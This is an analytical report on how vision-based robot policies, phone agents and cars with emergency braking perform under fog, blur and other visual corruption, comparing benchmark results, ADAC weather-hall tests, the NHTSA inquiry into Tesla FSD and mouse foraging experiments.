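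Those last scores come from the released version of the benchmark, which has 10,030 tasks. Fei and colleagues built it by removing tasks that all or most models had solved and rebalancing the rest. The best model without the extra training, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6% in total over all seven families. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a total of 87.8% for a model trained on the standard demonstrations, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5. The same model scored 98.2% in the original scenes. The gain in the total is large, but according to the paper, its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint. The lead over π0.5 is also only slightly larger than the differences between studies of the same model. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5 84.6%, about a point below the score implied by *ΔWAM*, and OpenVLA-OFT 71.4%, nearly two points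 above the original figure.

Running two policies on the same tasks gives a clearer comparison, because the tester can count the tasks that only one of them solves. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) did this on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one run of each. With one base model, its method solved 71 moved-camera tasks that the baseline failed and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With another, it gained 31 and lost 28. An improvement in the worst family on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

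### Restoring the image before the policy sees it

When an image is corrupted, a developer can try to repair it without changing the policy. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) placed a separate network between the camera and the policy to estimate the clean image from the corrupted one. They trained it on pairs of clean and corrupted frames, penalising differences in pixels and structure between its output and the clean frame. They also trained a second network to tell restored images from real ones, which pushed the first to produce sharper images.

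The researchers tested π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the ten longest LIBERO tasks, and SmolVLA on both LIBERO-10 and Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated handling tasks.

| Corruption | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | With restoration | SmolVLA, Meta-World | With restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 58% | 47% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 33% | 40.6% |
| Random noise | 87% | 79% | 27.6% | 34.6% |
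| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% | 20.6% | 32.2% |
| Black lines over a fifth | 62% | 89% | 20% | 41.4% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 40% | 43.3% |
| Average of the five corruptions | 56.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% | 38.4% |

For π0.5, restoration raised the minimum success rate from 2% to 79%, while the average rose by 29 points. The worst condition changed from black lines to random noise, where success was lower with restored images (79%) than with the noisy ones (87%). Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this drop among the recoveries. They give no trial count, but whole percentages would be consistent with 100 trials per condition. With that many trials, the eight-point drop could easily be chance, but the rise from 2% to 87% under black lines could not.

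These corruptions were new to the policies but not to the restoration network, which trained on the same five types, using clean frames from one successful run of each test task. Training on the test scenes matters most for the black square, which removes everything behind it. The network can fill the gap only from the surrounding pixels and what it learned about those scenes, so in an unfamiliar scene it might paint in the wrong object. The results support using restoration against known damage in a known workspace, but they are weak evidence that it would work on an unfamiliar corruption such as fog.

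How much the network reduces success in clear conditions depends on the policy. π0.5 lost one percentage point, but SmolVLA lost 11 on Meta-World and fell from 43% to 33% on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, the restored images also lowered SmolVLA's success with the black square and with random noise, and its lowest success rate rose only from 0% to 3%. The researchers suggest switching the network on only when the system detects a corruption. This would preserve success in clear conditions, provided the detector works on unseen corruptions.

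### Training the policy to ignore irrelevant changes

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, changed the policy instead. They fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 by trial and error on a simulated task, picking up an object and putting it on a plate. Varied training images alone do not tell a policy which changes should affect its movements, so the researchers made two altered copies of each image $o$. In $o_{\text{same}}$ the background is different and the distracting objects are gone, but the correct movement is the same. In $o_{\text{moved}}$ the target has a different position or rotation. The training then minimises

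$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D\big(\pi(o),\pi(o_{\text{same}})\big) - \beta\,\min\big\{c,\; D\big(\pi(o),\pi(o_{\text{moved}})\big)\big\}$$

Here $\pi(o)$ is the policy's probability distribution over movements, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. The $\alpha$ term penalises the policy for responding differently when something irrelevant changes, and the $\beta$ term rewards it for responding differently when the target moves, up to a cap $c$.

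The main results average four conditions, but one of them, a new target position, is not a perturbation. The clutter score is also an average, over two, four, six and eight distracting objects. The table below leaves out the moved target and uses the hardest level of clutter.

| Condition | OpenVLA, ordinary fine-tuning | With both terms | π0.5, ordinary fine-tuning | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
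| New table textures | 87.0% | 94.5% | 63.5% | 80.2% |
| New lighting | 72.1% | 80.5% | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Eight distracting objects | 56% | 72% | 21% | 33% |

For π0.5, Peng and colleagues report an average success rate of 62.9% with both terms, but 33% in the worst of these conditions, a crowded table. The method improved success in every condition.

Some test conditions were less familiar than others. Lighting was constant throughout training, and the altered copies did not change it, so it is the strongest test of an unfamiliar change. The gains of 8 and 23 points in the lighting test suggest that learning to ignore backgrounds also helped with lighting changes. The test textures were new, but the policies had trained on 16 others. In the clutter test, half of the distracting objects were new, and training had never included more than one at a time.

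In a separate experiment, π0.5 was trained with camera rotations of up to 20 degrees. At 28 degrees, it succeeded in 20.6% of trials after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.9% with the added terms. Within the training range, the two versions succeeded in 71.0% and 70.4% of trials, respectively, so the added terms barely reduced performance there. The method adds no computation after training, but it requires data on which pixels belong to the target, which a simulator provides exactly and a real camera does not. All the tests were in simulation.

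Most of the benefit came from the term for irrelevant changes, which on its own raised π0.5's four-condition average by 12.6 points. The term for moved targets added only 1.7 points on its own, and success with new target positions fell slightly. Together, the two terms added 16.6 points.

Peng and colleagues describe 128 trials in each of three runs, or 384 in total. OpenVLA's percentages are consistent with that total, but those for π0.5 are not; they would be consistent with 480 or 960 trials. Either number is large enough that trial-to-trial chance can't explain a gain of 23 points. It is less clear how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

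OpenVLA did much better than π0.5 in this test, although π0.5 is the stronger model on LIBERO-Plus. Under new lighting, OpenVLA succeeded 4.4% of the time on LIBERO-Plus and 72.1% of the time in this test, where both its training and its task were different. A robustness score therefore applies to one trained copy of a model on a particular task, and a buyer can't assume it holds for another copy with the same name.

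### Adapting when the corruption begins partway through

Restoration and fine-tuning both require preparation for visual change. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this preparation by using movements that the policy had already planned. From each image, SmolVLA predicts its next 50 movements but carries out only eight before taking a new image. The remaining 42 cover much of the same period as the next prediction. If fog arrives between the two images, those 42 movements are still based on a clear image.

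The method, called SALT, uses that leftover plan as a training target, adjusting a small set of the policy's weights to move its prediction from the foggy image closer to the plan. The policy then makes a new prediction, the robot carries out the first movements, and the rest become the next target. A detector starts this process when the image features change unusually fast from one observation to the next. The researchers set the detector's threshold using 20 clear runs and no corrupted images, so the corruptions were unseen.

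| | SmolVLA | With SALT | GR00T N1.7 | With SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71.5% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Fog | 46.0% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Average of five corruptions | 43.9% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worst corruption | 25.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% |

Each condition had 200 trials. The method helped most where the policy was weakest, so the minimum rose more than the average, by 17 and 14 points. It changed success in clear conditions by no more than one point. The researchers tested at moderate severity, with Gaussian blur half as wide as the widest in LIBERO-Plus, so 42% and 54% are not the worst results within that benchmark's range.

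SALT would give little help to a robot that starts work with a dirty lens, because its benefit depends on a clear view before the corruption begins. When the corruption was present from the first image, SmolVLA's average success rate was 32.5% without SALT and 32.9% with it. Under Gaussian blur, the rates were 3.5% and 8.0%, far below the scores in the table.

Adaptation also delays the robot, which waits for each prediction. On a fast graphics processor, a SmolVLA prediction took about 135 milliseconds without an update and about 559 with one. On average, SALT made predictions take 1.5 times as long in clear conditions and 2.9 times as long under corruption. The detector triggered adaptation in 26.5% of SmolVLA's clear trials, apparently without much harm. With GR00T, it missed most of the trials with fog or motion blur, though those corruptions had little effect on that model's performance.

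The results on a physical arm were weaker. Lee and colleagues ran SmolVLA on three table-top tasks under digital blur, digital fog, switched-off lights and a mesh over one camera, with 20 trials for each combination. They focus on a progress score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. SALT raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.61. Counting only finished tasks, the arm succeeded in 21 of 240 trials without SALT and 47 of 240 with it, compared with 30 of 60 in clear conditions. The worst case did not improve. The arm placed two toy cats in cups in 16 of 20 clear trials, but in fog it failed all 20 trials without SALT and all 20 with it. Even so, 20 failures in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

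The three methods can't be ranked from these studies. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues report a clear score of 43% for SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, while Lee and colleagues report 71.5% for the same model and tasks. The studies use different trained copies of the model, apply different corruptions and start them at different times. A fair ranking would test each method on the same trained copy, under corruptions that none of the methods had used in training.

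### When success and safety move differently

A success rate measures how often robots fail, but not how dangerous the failures are. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports both a success rate and a safety cost for simulated robots. A trial counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any safety violations. The safety cost is the sum of the violations in a trial, averaged over all trials.

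ShieldVLA fine-tunes a policy using an additional network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, the training rewards only progress on the task. Otherwise, it rewards only a return to safety. The researchers compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises expected violations throughout. They then changed the scene's colours, lighting, or both to settings that had not appeared in training, and ran at least 200 trials per condition.

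Violations occur only in trials that count as failures, so the cost per failed trial, shown in the last column, is the average cost divided by the failure rate.

| Task and change | Method | Success | Safety cost | Cost per failed trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, new colours and lighting | SafeVLA | 34% → 30% | 14.6 → 22.7 | 22 → 32 |
| Wheeled robot, new colours and lighting | ShieldVLA | 54% → 51% | 6.9 → 10.7 | 15 → 22 |
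| Indoor navigation, new lighting | SafeVLA | 59% → 59% | 1.82 → 2.33 | 4.4 → 5.7 |
| Indoor navigation, new lighting | ShieldVLA | 68% → 64% | 1.44 → 0.91 | 4.5 → 2.5 |

Under new colours and lighting, the wheeled robot's success with SafeVLA fell by four points, which could be chance, but its safety cost rose by more than half. A tester who recorded only success would have concluded that the change hardly mattered. In indoor navigation, new lighting left SafeVLA's success unchanged but raised its safety cost by 28%. With ShieldVLA, the same change made the robot fail slightly more often, but its safety cost also fell, meaning it behaved less dangerously.

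ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every condition, but its cost on the wheeled robot still rose by 55%, as did SafeVLA's. Each score for a changed condition averages several colours or lighting settings, so the worst of them may have been more harmful than the average.

In Tayal and Nambi's description of ShieldVLA, the safety network guides only the training, and the finished robot runs without it. Any extra caution in an unfamiliar scene must therefore come from what the policy learned. This conflicts with their suggestion that the network becomes more cautious in such a scene and steers the robot away from danger sooner. The conflict doesn't affect the cost figures, but those figures don't show why ShieldVLA was safer.

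### Phone agents and changed displays

Some vision-based agents act on a screen instead of in a room. A phone agent looks at a screenshot, chooses where to tap or what to type, then looks at the next screenshot. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on altered versions of 116 phone tasks and reports that all eight agents' success rates fell, by between 13 and 36 percentage points.

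Only some of that loss is visual. The researchers used three kinds of change:

- display changes, such as a larger font, a new colour theme or a rotated screen
- failed actions, such as a tap that the phone ignores or carries out late
- interruptions, such as adverts, permission requests and notifications

Some display changes are not strictly perturbations, because they change the correct action. A new colour theme leaves every button in place, but rotating the screen moves the buttons, so the agent has to tap somewhere else.

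The table gives the drop in success for four of the agents, in percentage points.

| Agent | Display changes | Failed actions | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 25.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 13.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

Display changes caused the largest loss in only one of these four agents, and the losses they caused range from 3.5 to 34.7 points. This doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that display changes cause the largest and most uniform losses. All three of UI-TARS-7B-SFT's drops are also below the overall range of 13 to 36 points.

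The clear scores for the two UI-TARS agents come from an earlier paper by their developers, so a different test set-up could explain part of their apparent loss or resilience. It is safer to quote the range for the six GUI-Owl agents, which lost between 13.4 and 24.6 points overall, because the researchers tested them in both conditions.

Each task had one fixed change. The percentages for the two GUI-Owl agents in the table are consistent with 44 tasks with display changes, 28 with failed actions and 44 with interruptions, so a loss of 13.6 points would be six tasks out of 44. The three groups also differ in difficulty. In clear conditions, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B solved 54.5% of the display tasks but only 31.8% of the interruption tasks, so its score had less room to fall in the interruption group.

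The researchers inspected failed runs and found that display changes led agents to tap where a button would normally be, miss, and tap the same spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times. The agents could have recovered by locating the button in the new screenshot, but they often didn't.

Liu and colleagues added a check that runs before each action and looks for repeated failures, actions without effect, interruptions and loss of the original goal. With GUI-Owl-7B, the check reduced the number of failed tasks from 60 to 50 under the changes and from 44 to 35 in clear conditions. The agent improved in both conditions, but the gap between them barely narrowed, from 16 tasks to 15.

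All eight agents are open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Neither AndroidReality nor the robot studies above tested the largest proprietary multimodal models on degraded images, so these results do not show how well those models would act in the same conditions.

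## How cars and human drivers perform in fog

Cars allow a more direct comparison with people than robot arms or phone agents do, since people drive the same roads in the same weather. In spring 2026 ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, tested the automatic emergency braking of six current cars in artificial rain and fog. A person drives the car and the system brakes only when a collision is close, so the test covers only one late driving decision. Four of the six cars also have radar, so their results don't show what an agent could do with camera images alone.

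### Six cars in a weather hall

ADAC tested driver assistance systems in a hall of about 1,600 square metres in Roding, Bavaria. Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel* describes rain and fog of several intensities, and one scenario in which a spotlight imitated a low sun behind the fog. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards either a stationary dummy car with its rear lights on or an adult dummy crossing the road at 5 km/h. According to Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?*, ADAC ran each scenario three times, or twice if the first two results agreed.

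Interia is the table's source for the scores, most of the sensors and the behaviour of the Subaru, the VW and the BYD. Auto-Medienportal describes how the Mercedes, the Nio and the Tesla behaved, and Aktuálně.cz lists the BYD's sensors. Avto.info's *100-odstotno delujoča asistenca ne obstaja* reports that the Subaru missed both obstacles in very dense fog. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.

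| Car | Sensors | ADAC score | Behaviour in dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | Camera, radar | 92% | Detected the obstacles and stopped in time |
| Nio EL6 | Camera, radar, lidar | 88% | Reacted too little or not at all below 20 m visibility |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras only | 78% | Warned the driver, but made no emergency stop in the harder cases |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera only | 77% | Missed both obstacles, but told the driver about the poor visibility and switched off |
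| VW T-Roc | Camera, radar | 65% | Stopped working |
| BYD Seal | Camera, radar | 38% | Hardly reacted and gave no warning |

The cars' sensors explain little of the differences in score. The Mercedes, the VW and the BYD all combine a camera with radar, yet their scores range from 92% to 38%. The Nio did poorly despite having lidar, which Interia attributes to laser light reflecting off the water droplets.

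Auto-Medienportal reports that in the harder cases the Tesla recognised the obstacle or issued a warning, but did not brake. Where it recognised the obstacle, its cameras had supplied enough information, but the software did not stop the car.

The Mercedes made its one reported mistake in milder weather, so a test in only the densest fog would have missed it. The car began to brake for the crossing pedestrian and then stopped braking for no apparent reason. Interia reports that this happened in light fog with rain, while AutoWeek's *Rijhulpsystemen veel onbetrouwbaarder bij slecht weer* reports light rain. Vezess contradicts both, describing emergency braking for an obstacle that wasn't there.

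ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports that in a later ADAC test, in October, the emergency braking of six current cars reacted late or not at all to pedestrians in reflective clothing at night. Reflective clothing makes pedestrians easier for people to see, so few testers would have listed it as a harmful condition.

### How much two or three runs can show

If a car succeeds in both of two runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 34% to 100%, and if it fails both, the interval is 0% to 66%. The results therefore can't distinguish a car that always stops in dense fog from one that stops half the time. A car that stops in 80% of runs would stop in both of the first two 64% of the time, and ADAC would then have moved on to the next scenario.

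The rule for the third run also introduces a small bias, which matters less than the width of the intervals. If a car's true success rate is 80%, the share of successful runs under this rule averages about 83%, because ADAC ends a scenario early more often after two successes than after two failures.

The pattern across cars is stronger evidence, because five cars from five manufacturers had serious trouble in dense fog, which is hard to explain by bad luck in a few runs. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by 4activeSystems, the company that supplied the dummies, also describes dense fog as the main difficulty and the Mercedes as the exception. The ranking of the cars is less certain, especially between the Tesla and the Subaru, which are one point apart. ADAC tested only one version of each car's software, and an update could change the result.

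ADAC's percentages are not success rates in fog. The Subaru scored 77% despite missing both obstacles in very dense fog, so its score must include credit for its performance in milder weather, for its warning, or for both. Avto.info is therefore mistaken in interpreting the Mercedes's 92% to mean that the system failed in the other 8% of cases. A buyer who wants to know the worst case can find it in the dense-fog results, where several cars probably had a success rate near zero.

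Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, has so far tested emergency braking in good weather. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) describes how the 2026 rating makes robustness a core element and varies the test scenarios more widely. However, Interia reports that Euro NCAP will rely on manufacturers' data for bad weather, and that ADAC ran its own test to check whether such data can be trusted. The gap between the Mercedes and the BYD is a good reason for independent tests.

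### Tesla's driving software and the US regulator

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is closer to the agents in this report, because it steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches using only cameras. But Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* classes it as Level 2 driver assistance, which means a person must supervise it at all times.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. The case began as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA checks whether a defect may exist. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. The investigation covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The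 crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

NHTSA is concerned with what Tesla's FSD software does when its cameras can't see well. FSD includes a program that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this program failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, and FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the program, but according to further analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

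The case was still open in late July, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American news site Electrek. On 2 July NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for missing the deadline. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned Tesla's poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

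The investigation is better evidence of how the system fails than of how often. The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody has published how far these cars drove on FSD in fog, dust or glare. NHTSA also suspects that crashes were under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying every relevant one.

Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped and that such conditions have little effect on radar or lidar. The Mercedes's performance in dense fog fits the claim about radar, but the Nio had both radar and lidar, and its performance doesn't fit the claim about lidar.

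### How people drive in fog

Researchers disagree about whether fog distorts a driver's sense of speed. In *Speed Perception Fogs Up as Visibility Drops* (1998), Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle asked people to compare the speeds of simulated driving scenes. Foggy scenes seemed slower than clear ones moving at the same speed. When participants then had to drive at a set speed in a simulator, they drove faster as the fog thickened. This suggested that drivers may crash in fog because they speed up without noticing.

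*Foggy Perception Slows Us Down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion for realistic fog. The researchers also combined speed comparisons with simulated driving, but they varied how contrast loss depended on distance. When contrast was reduced equally for near and far objects, people underestimated their speed, as in the earlier study. When it was reduced more for distant objects, as in real fog, people overestimated their speed and slowed down. People underestimated their speed again in an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects more than distant ones.

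The later study is the better guide to real fog because it separates the two effects and explains the earlier result. It also shows that the choice of filter affects people as well as agents. Fog laid evenly over the image, like the painted fog in ImageNet-C, could reverse whether a human driver speeds up or slows down.

Neither study reports a success rate for human drivers that can be compared with a car's. A driver who slows down may still be going too fast to stop, and because a simulator poses no danger, it may not show how much people slow down out of caution.

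Auto-Medienportal's *Tagfahrlicht reicht nicht aus bei schlechter Sicht* (2013) reports 386 crashes with injuries due to fog in Germany in 2012, and lists poor visibility and excessive speed as the main causes of serious ones. The figure is old, and calculating a risk from it would require the distance people drove in fog that year. It also includes crashes involving drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas most comparisons with an automated car are with a sober, attentive driver.

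### Whether an alert driver would have done better

Touring, a Belgian motoring club, worked with ADAC on the weather-hall test. Welingelichte Kringen quotes Touring's spokesman, Joost Kaesemans, as saying that present sensor technology does no better in bad weather than an alert human driver. In the test, the cars approached at a fixed speed and ADAC recorded what their braking systems did. The published descriptions mention no human drivers as subjects, so the comparison with people is Touring's opinion about the results rather than a finding.

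A rough calculation suggests that it could be wrong for the best car. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 km/h, on a damp road that allows 6 m/s², a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 18 m. A system that reacts in half a second needs about 10 m. In fog with 20 m visibility, by the 2% convention, about 3% of an unlit object's contrast remains at 18 m and 14% at 10 m. The system can wait for a much clearer image and still stop.

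This doesn't prove that the Mercedes outperforms human drivers. The reaction times are assumptions, the dummy car's rear lights would be visible from further away, and a person might recognise a faint shape that the software misses. A careful driver would also slow down, which the test did not allow. To settle the question, researchers would have to test unsuspecting drivers in the same hall and the same fog. Each driver would expect a pedestrian after the first run, so the test would need many drivers.

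Regulators face the same difficulty. Automated lane keeping systems must drive like a "competent and careful human driver". In TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024), the human-factors researcher Esra van Dam asks what that means and how to measure it.

### Why slowing down should count

A driver in fog can make the task easier by slowing down. The table is for fog with 50 m visibility, with the same reaction time of 1.5 seconds and deceleration of 6 m/s² as above.

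| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Contrast left at that distance | Latest useful warning before reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 18 m | 24% | 2.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 37 m | 6% | 2.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 74 m | 0.3% | 3.4 s |

At 80 km/h the driver can't stop for an unlit object that first becomes visible at 50 m. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h roughly quadruples the contrast at the last point where braking still helps. German law also requires lower speeds in fog, with a limit of 50 km/h when visibility is below 50 m, according to Auto-Medienportal's *Ratgeber*. At 20 m visibility even that is too fast, because this driver could stop in time only at about 32 km/h or less.

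A test at a fixed speed doesn't reward slowing down in fog. ADAC had good reason to fix the speed, since emergency braking doesn't control a car's normal driving speed and the cars had to face identical conditions. A test of an agent that controls the whole car should let the agent choose its speed, and should allow enough time for it to slow down in fog without failing. Testers should then report the speed alongside the success rate, because an agent that drives very slowly in clear weather is hardly useful.

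Braking also deserves some credit when it slows the car but doesn't prevent the collision. A car that slows from 30 to 15 km/h before impact has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy. In a plain success rate, this counts the same as hitting the pedestrian at full speed.

### Scoring warnings, handovers and refusals

ADAC regards the Subaru's behaviour as exemplary because the system warned the driver that visibility was too poor and switched itself off, so the driver knew not to rely on it. The BYD hardly reacted either, but it appeared to be working normally. A score that counts only collisions would not distinguish these two failures, although only the BYD's driver had reason to expect help.

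A warning should count as a safe handover only if it comes early enough to prevent a collision. Under the table's assumptions, at 80 km/h it must come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs longer. Interia reports that the Tesla warned the driver in every ADAC scenario, but without the timing it's unclear whether the warnings would have prevented a collision. NHTSA is concerned about late alerts from FSD.

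A robotaxi has no driver to warn, but it can slow down, pull over or refuse to set out. *KI zieht die Notbremse*, from Otto-von-Guericke-Universität Magdeburg, describes a program developed there that detects when weather has made the sensor data unreliable and, if in doubt, triggers a safe response such as stopping. But stopping is safe only in a suitable place. In April 2023 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that five Waymo robotaxis had stopped in a city street in thick fog and held up traffic. A test should therefore record where the car stopped and whether it was blocking a lane.

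This invented example shows why the score should count refusals. Two agents and a car that never leaves the garage each receive 1,000 requests for trips in fog. A completed trip earns one point, a refused trip loses one, and a crash loses 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trips | 980 | 699 | 0 |
| Refused trips | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Completion rate | 98% | 69.9% | 0% |
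| Score | −1,020 | 299 | −1,000 |

Agent A completes far more trips than agent B, but it has a lower score than agent B and a slightly lower score than the parked car. This ranking depends on the penalty for a crash. If each crash loses $L$ points, agent A scores $980 - 20L$ and agent B scores $399 - L$, so agent B is ahead whenever $L$ is above about 31. A tester should choose $L$ before the test and publish the three counts so that readers can apply their own penalty.

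The crash rate alone would also be misleading, because the parked car never crashes. Agent B's 99.9% success rate on the trips it accepted would be misleading as well, because it may have refused the hardest ones. A fair comparison gives both agents the same list of requests and includes refusals in the total.

Testers also need to count refusals and sudden stops in clear weather, where most of them are mistakes. Brecht Vanhaelewyn, a motoring journalist quoted in AutoWeek, complains that emergency-braking tests never look at false alarms, such as braking for a shadow or a wet road marking. He argues that drivers learn to ignore the warnings and that a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. How much harm false alarms cause is uncertain. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed that investigation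 in July because the demonstrated hazard was low. A developer could still make a car look safe in fog by having it brake at every faint shape, and clear-weather trials with nothing in the road would expose this.

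## Making a comparison between an animal and an agent fair

ADAC published no scores for human drivers, but mice and agents took the same foraging test. Their scores still may not be comparable, because a mouse that sees well can fail when it is no longer thirsty, and an agent that trained in fog can succeed there without being robust to unseen conditions.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system is capable of, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A difference in performance is evidence of a difference in competence only if the conditions didn't put one side at a disadvantage. For example, some computer-generated images look like static to people, yet image classifiers label them confidently. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from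 the labels available to the classifier, people picked the classifier's label more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference came from the range of answers each side could give.

For the foraging task, a tester should match what the mouse and the agent see, how they can move, how long they have, what they experienced beforehand and whether they can learn during the test. The tester should also choose the performance measure before seeing any scores.

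| | Mice | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| View | Three screens, 200° wide | One image, about 62° wide |
| Detail | 16 pixels per degree | 2.5 pixels per degree |
| Movement | Running on a ball | Three output numbers |
| Time limit | Five seconds | Five seconds |
| Training conditions | Clear air | Clear air, fog or both |
| Learning during the test | Possible | None, because the network is frozen |
| Motivation | Thirst, which fades as the mouse drinks | None needed |

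### Matching the view and the movements

The mouse's screens have over six times as many pixels per degree as the agent's image, but a mouse can't see that much detail. Schneider and colleagues estimate that even the agent's image is about 2.4 times as fine as mouse vision. So the mouse's view is blurrier than the agent's, but it is also wider. The extra width matters little at the start, because the target always appears within 30° of straight ahead. But after a wrong turn, the mouse may still see the target on a side screen, while an agent without memory has lost it.

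The same perturbation can look different to the animal and the agent. A cloud of fine particles might be visible to a mouse on large screens but average out in the agent's small image. To check, the tester can save both views from the same position and compare how strongly the target contrasts with its background in each. Training one extra agent on a 200° image, blurred to match mouse vision, would show how much the difference in view affects the score.

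Movement is harder to match. A mouse must physically turn the ball, and Schneider and colleagues set the ball's sensitivity to suit the animals. The mouse must average at least 15 cm per second, including any time it spends looking around, to cover 0.77 m in five seconds. A tester could limit the agent to the speeds and accelerations recorded from the mice.

Mice also use movement to see better. *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (EPFL, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice walked freely in front of a screen. The scene changed with each mouse's position, as if the screen were a window. The mice had learned to walk to the side showing a white teardrop and avoid a black one. The researchers then hid most of each shape behind virtual walls with a narrow gap between them. In the hardest condition of the first experiment, only 10% of each shape was visible from the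 starting area, but more came into view as the mouse approached.

Across five levels of concealment, the less the mice could see, the closer they went before choosing. They also slowed down, took more winding paths, and sometimes turned back after a new view. In the hardest conditions, mice that went closer tended to choose correctly more often, which suggests that the extra views helped. The mice did this from their first encounter with hidden shapes. The abstract of *Visual uncertainty and task demands shape active sensing strategies in mice*, by Benquet, Sainsbury and colleagues, calls this behaviour infotaxis, or movement in search of information.

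Holding a mouse's head still doesn't fully remove its ability to seek out visual information. Ghani and Yang (2026), in *Active sensing during a visual perceptual decision-making task*, studied mice that used a wheel to move a pattern on a screen. When the pattern was faint, some mice wiggled the wheel, and their accuracy rose on those trials. The wiggling moved the pattern back and forth about 11.5 times a second, close to the rate at which rodents are most sensitive to contrast. *Mouse saccades in a virtual-reality foraging task are goal directed* reports that head-fixed mice can also move their eyes to collect useful information. The foraging agent's camera, by contrast, turns only when the agent does.

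These strategies take time, so the same time limit can restrict one side more than the other. Suppose a mouse runs at 20 cm per second and an agent moves at 40. The mouse needs 3.9 of its five seconds to cover the distance to the target, which leaves 1.1 seconds for hesitation and detours. The agent has 3.1 seconds to spare. If the mouse slows down in fog to see better, it may recognise the target and still run out of time. Testing both with limits of five and ten seconds would show how many of the mouse's failures are due to the limit.

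### Matching experience before and during the test

The mice had trained only in clear air, so a fair comparison in fog needs an agent that also trained only in clear air. Testing on just the three hidden perturbations would also avoid this problem, but the agent could still have seen similar changes through augmentation or pretraining.

The mice also had a lifetime of visual experience. They were 18 to 50 weeks old and lived with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness each day, so dim surroundings were familiar to them. No agent can be given an equivalent history. Researchers can say that a condition was new to a mouse *in this task*, but not that the mouse had never seen anything like it.

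Schneider and colleagues don't say how many perturbed trials each mouse had completed before the six baseline sessions, so we can't tell how long the perturbations stayed new. If those sessions were split evenly among the three mice, each mouse had two, and any perturbation that appeared in both was no longer new in the second.

The mice could also learn during a session, whereas the agents' networks could not change during the test. The mice received 5 to 15 microlitres of water for each successful trial, and Schneider and colleagues mention no exception for perturbed trials. A mouse that found the target in fog was therefore rewarded for what it had just done. Schneider wrote in an earlier conference abstract that both mice and agents "adapted" to the perturbations, but didn't say whether the mice improved with practice.

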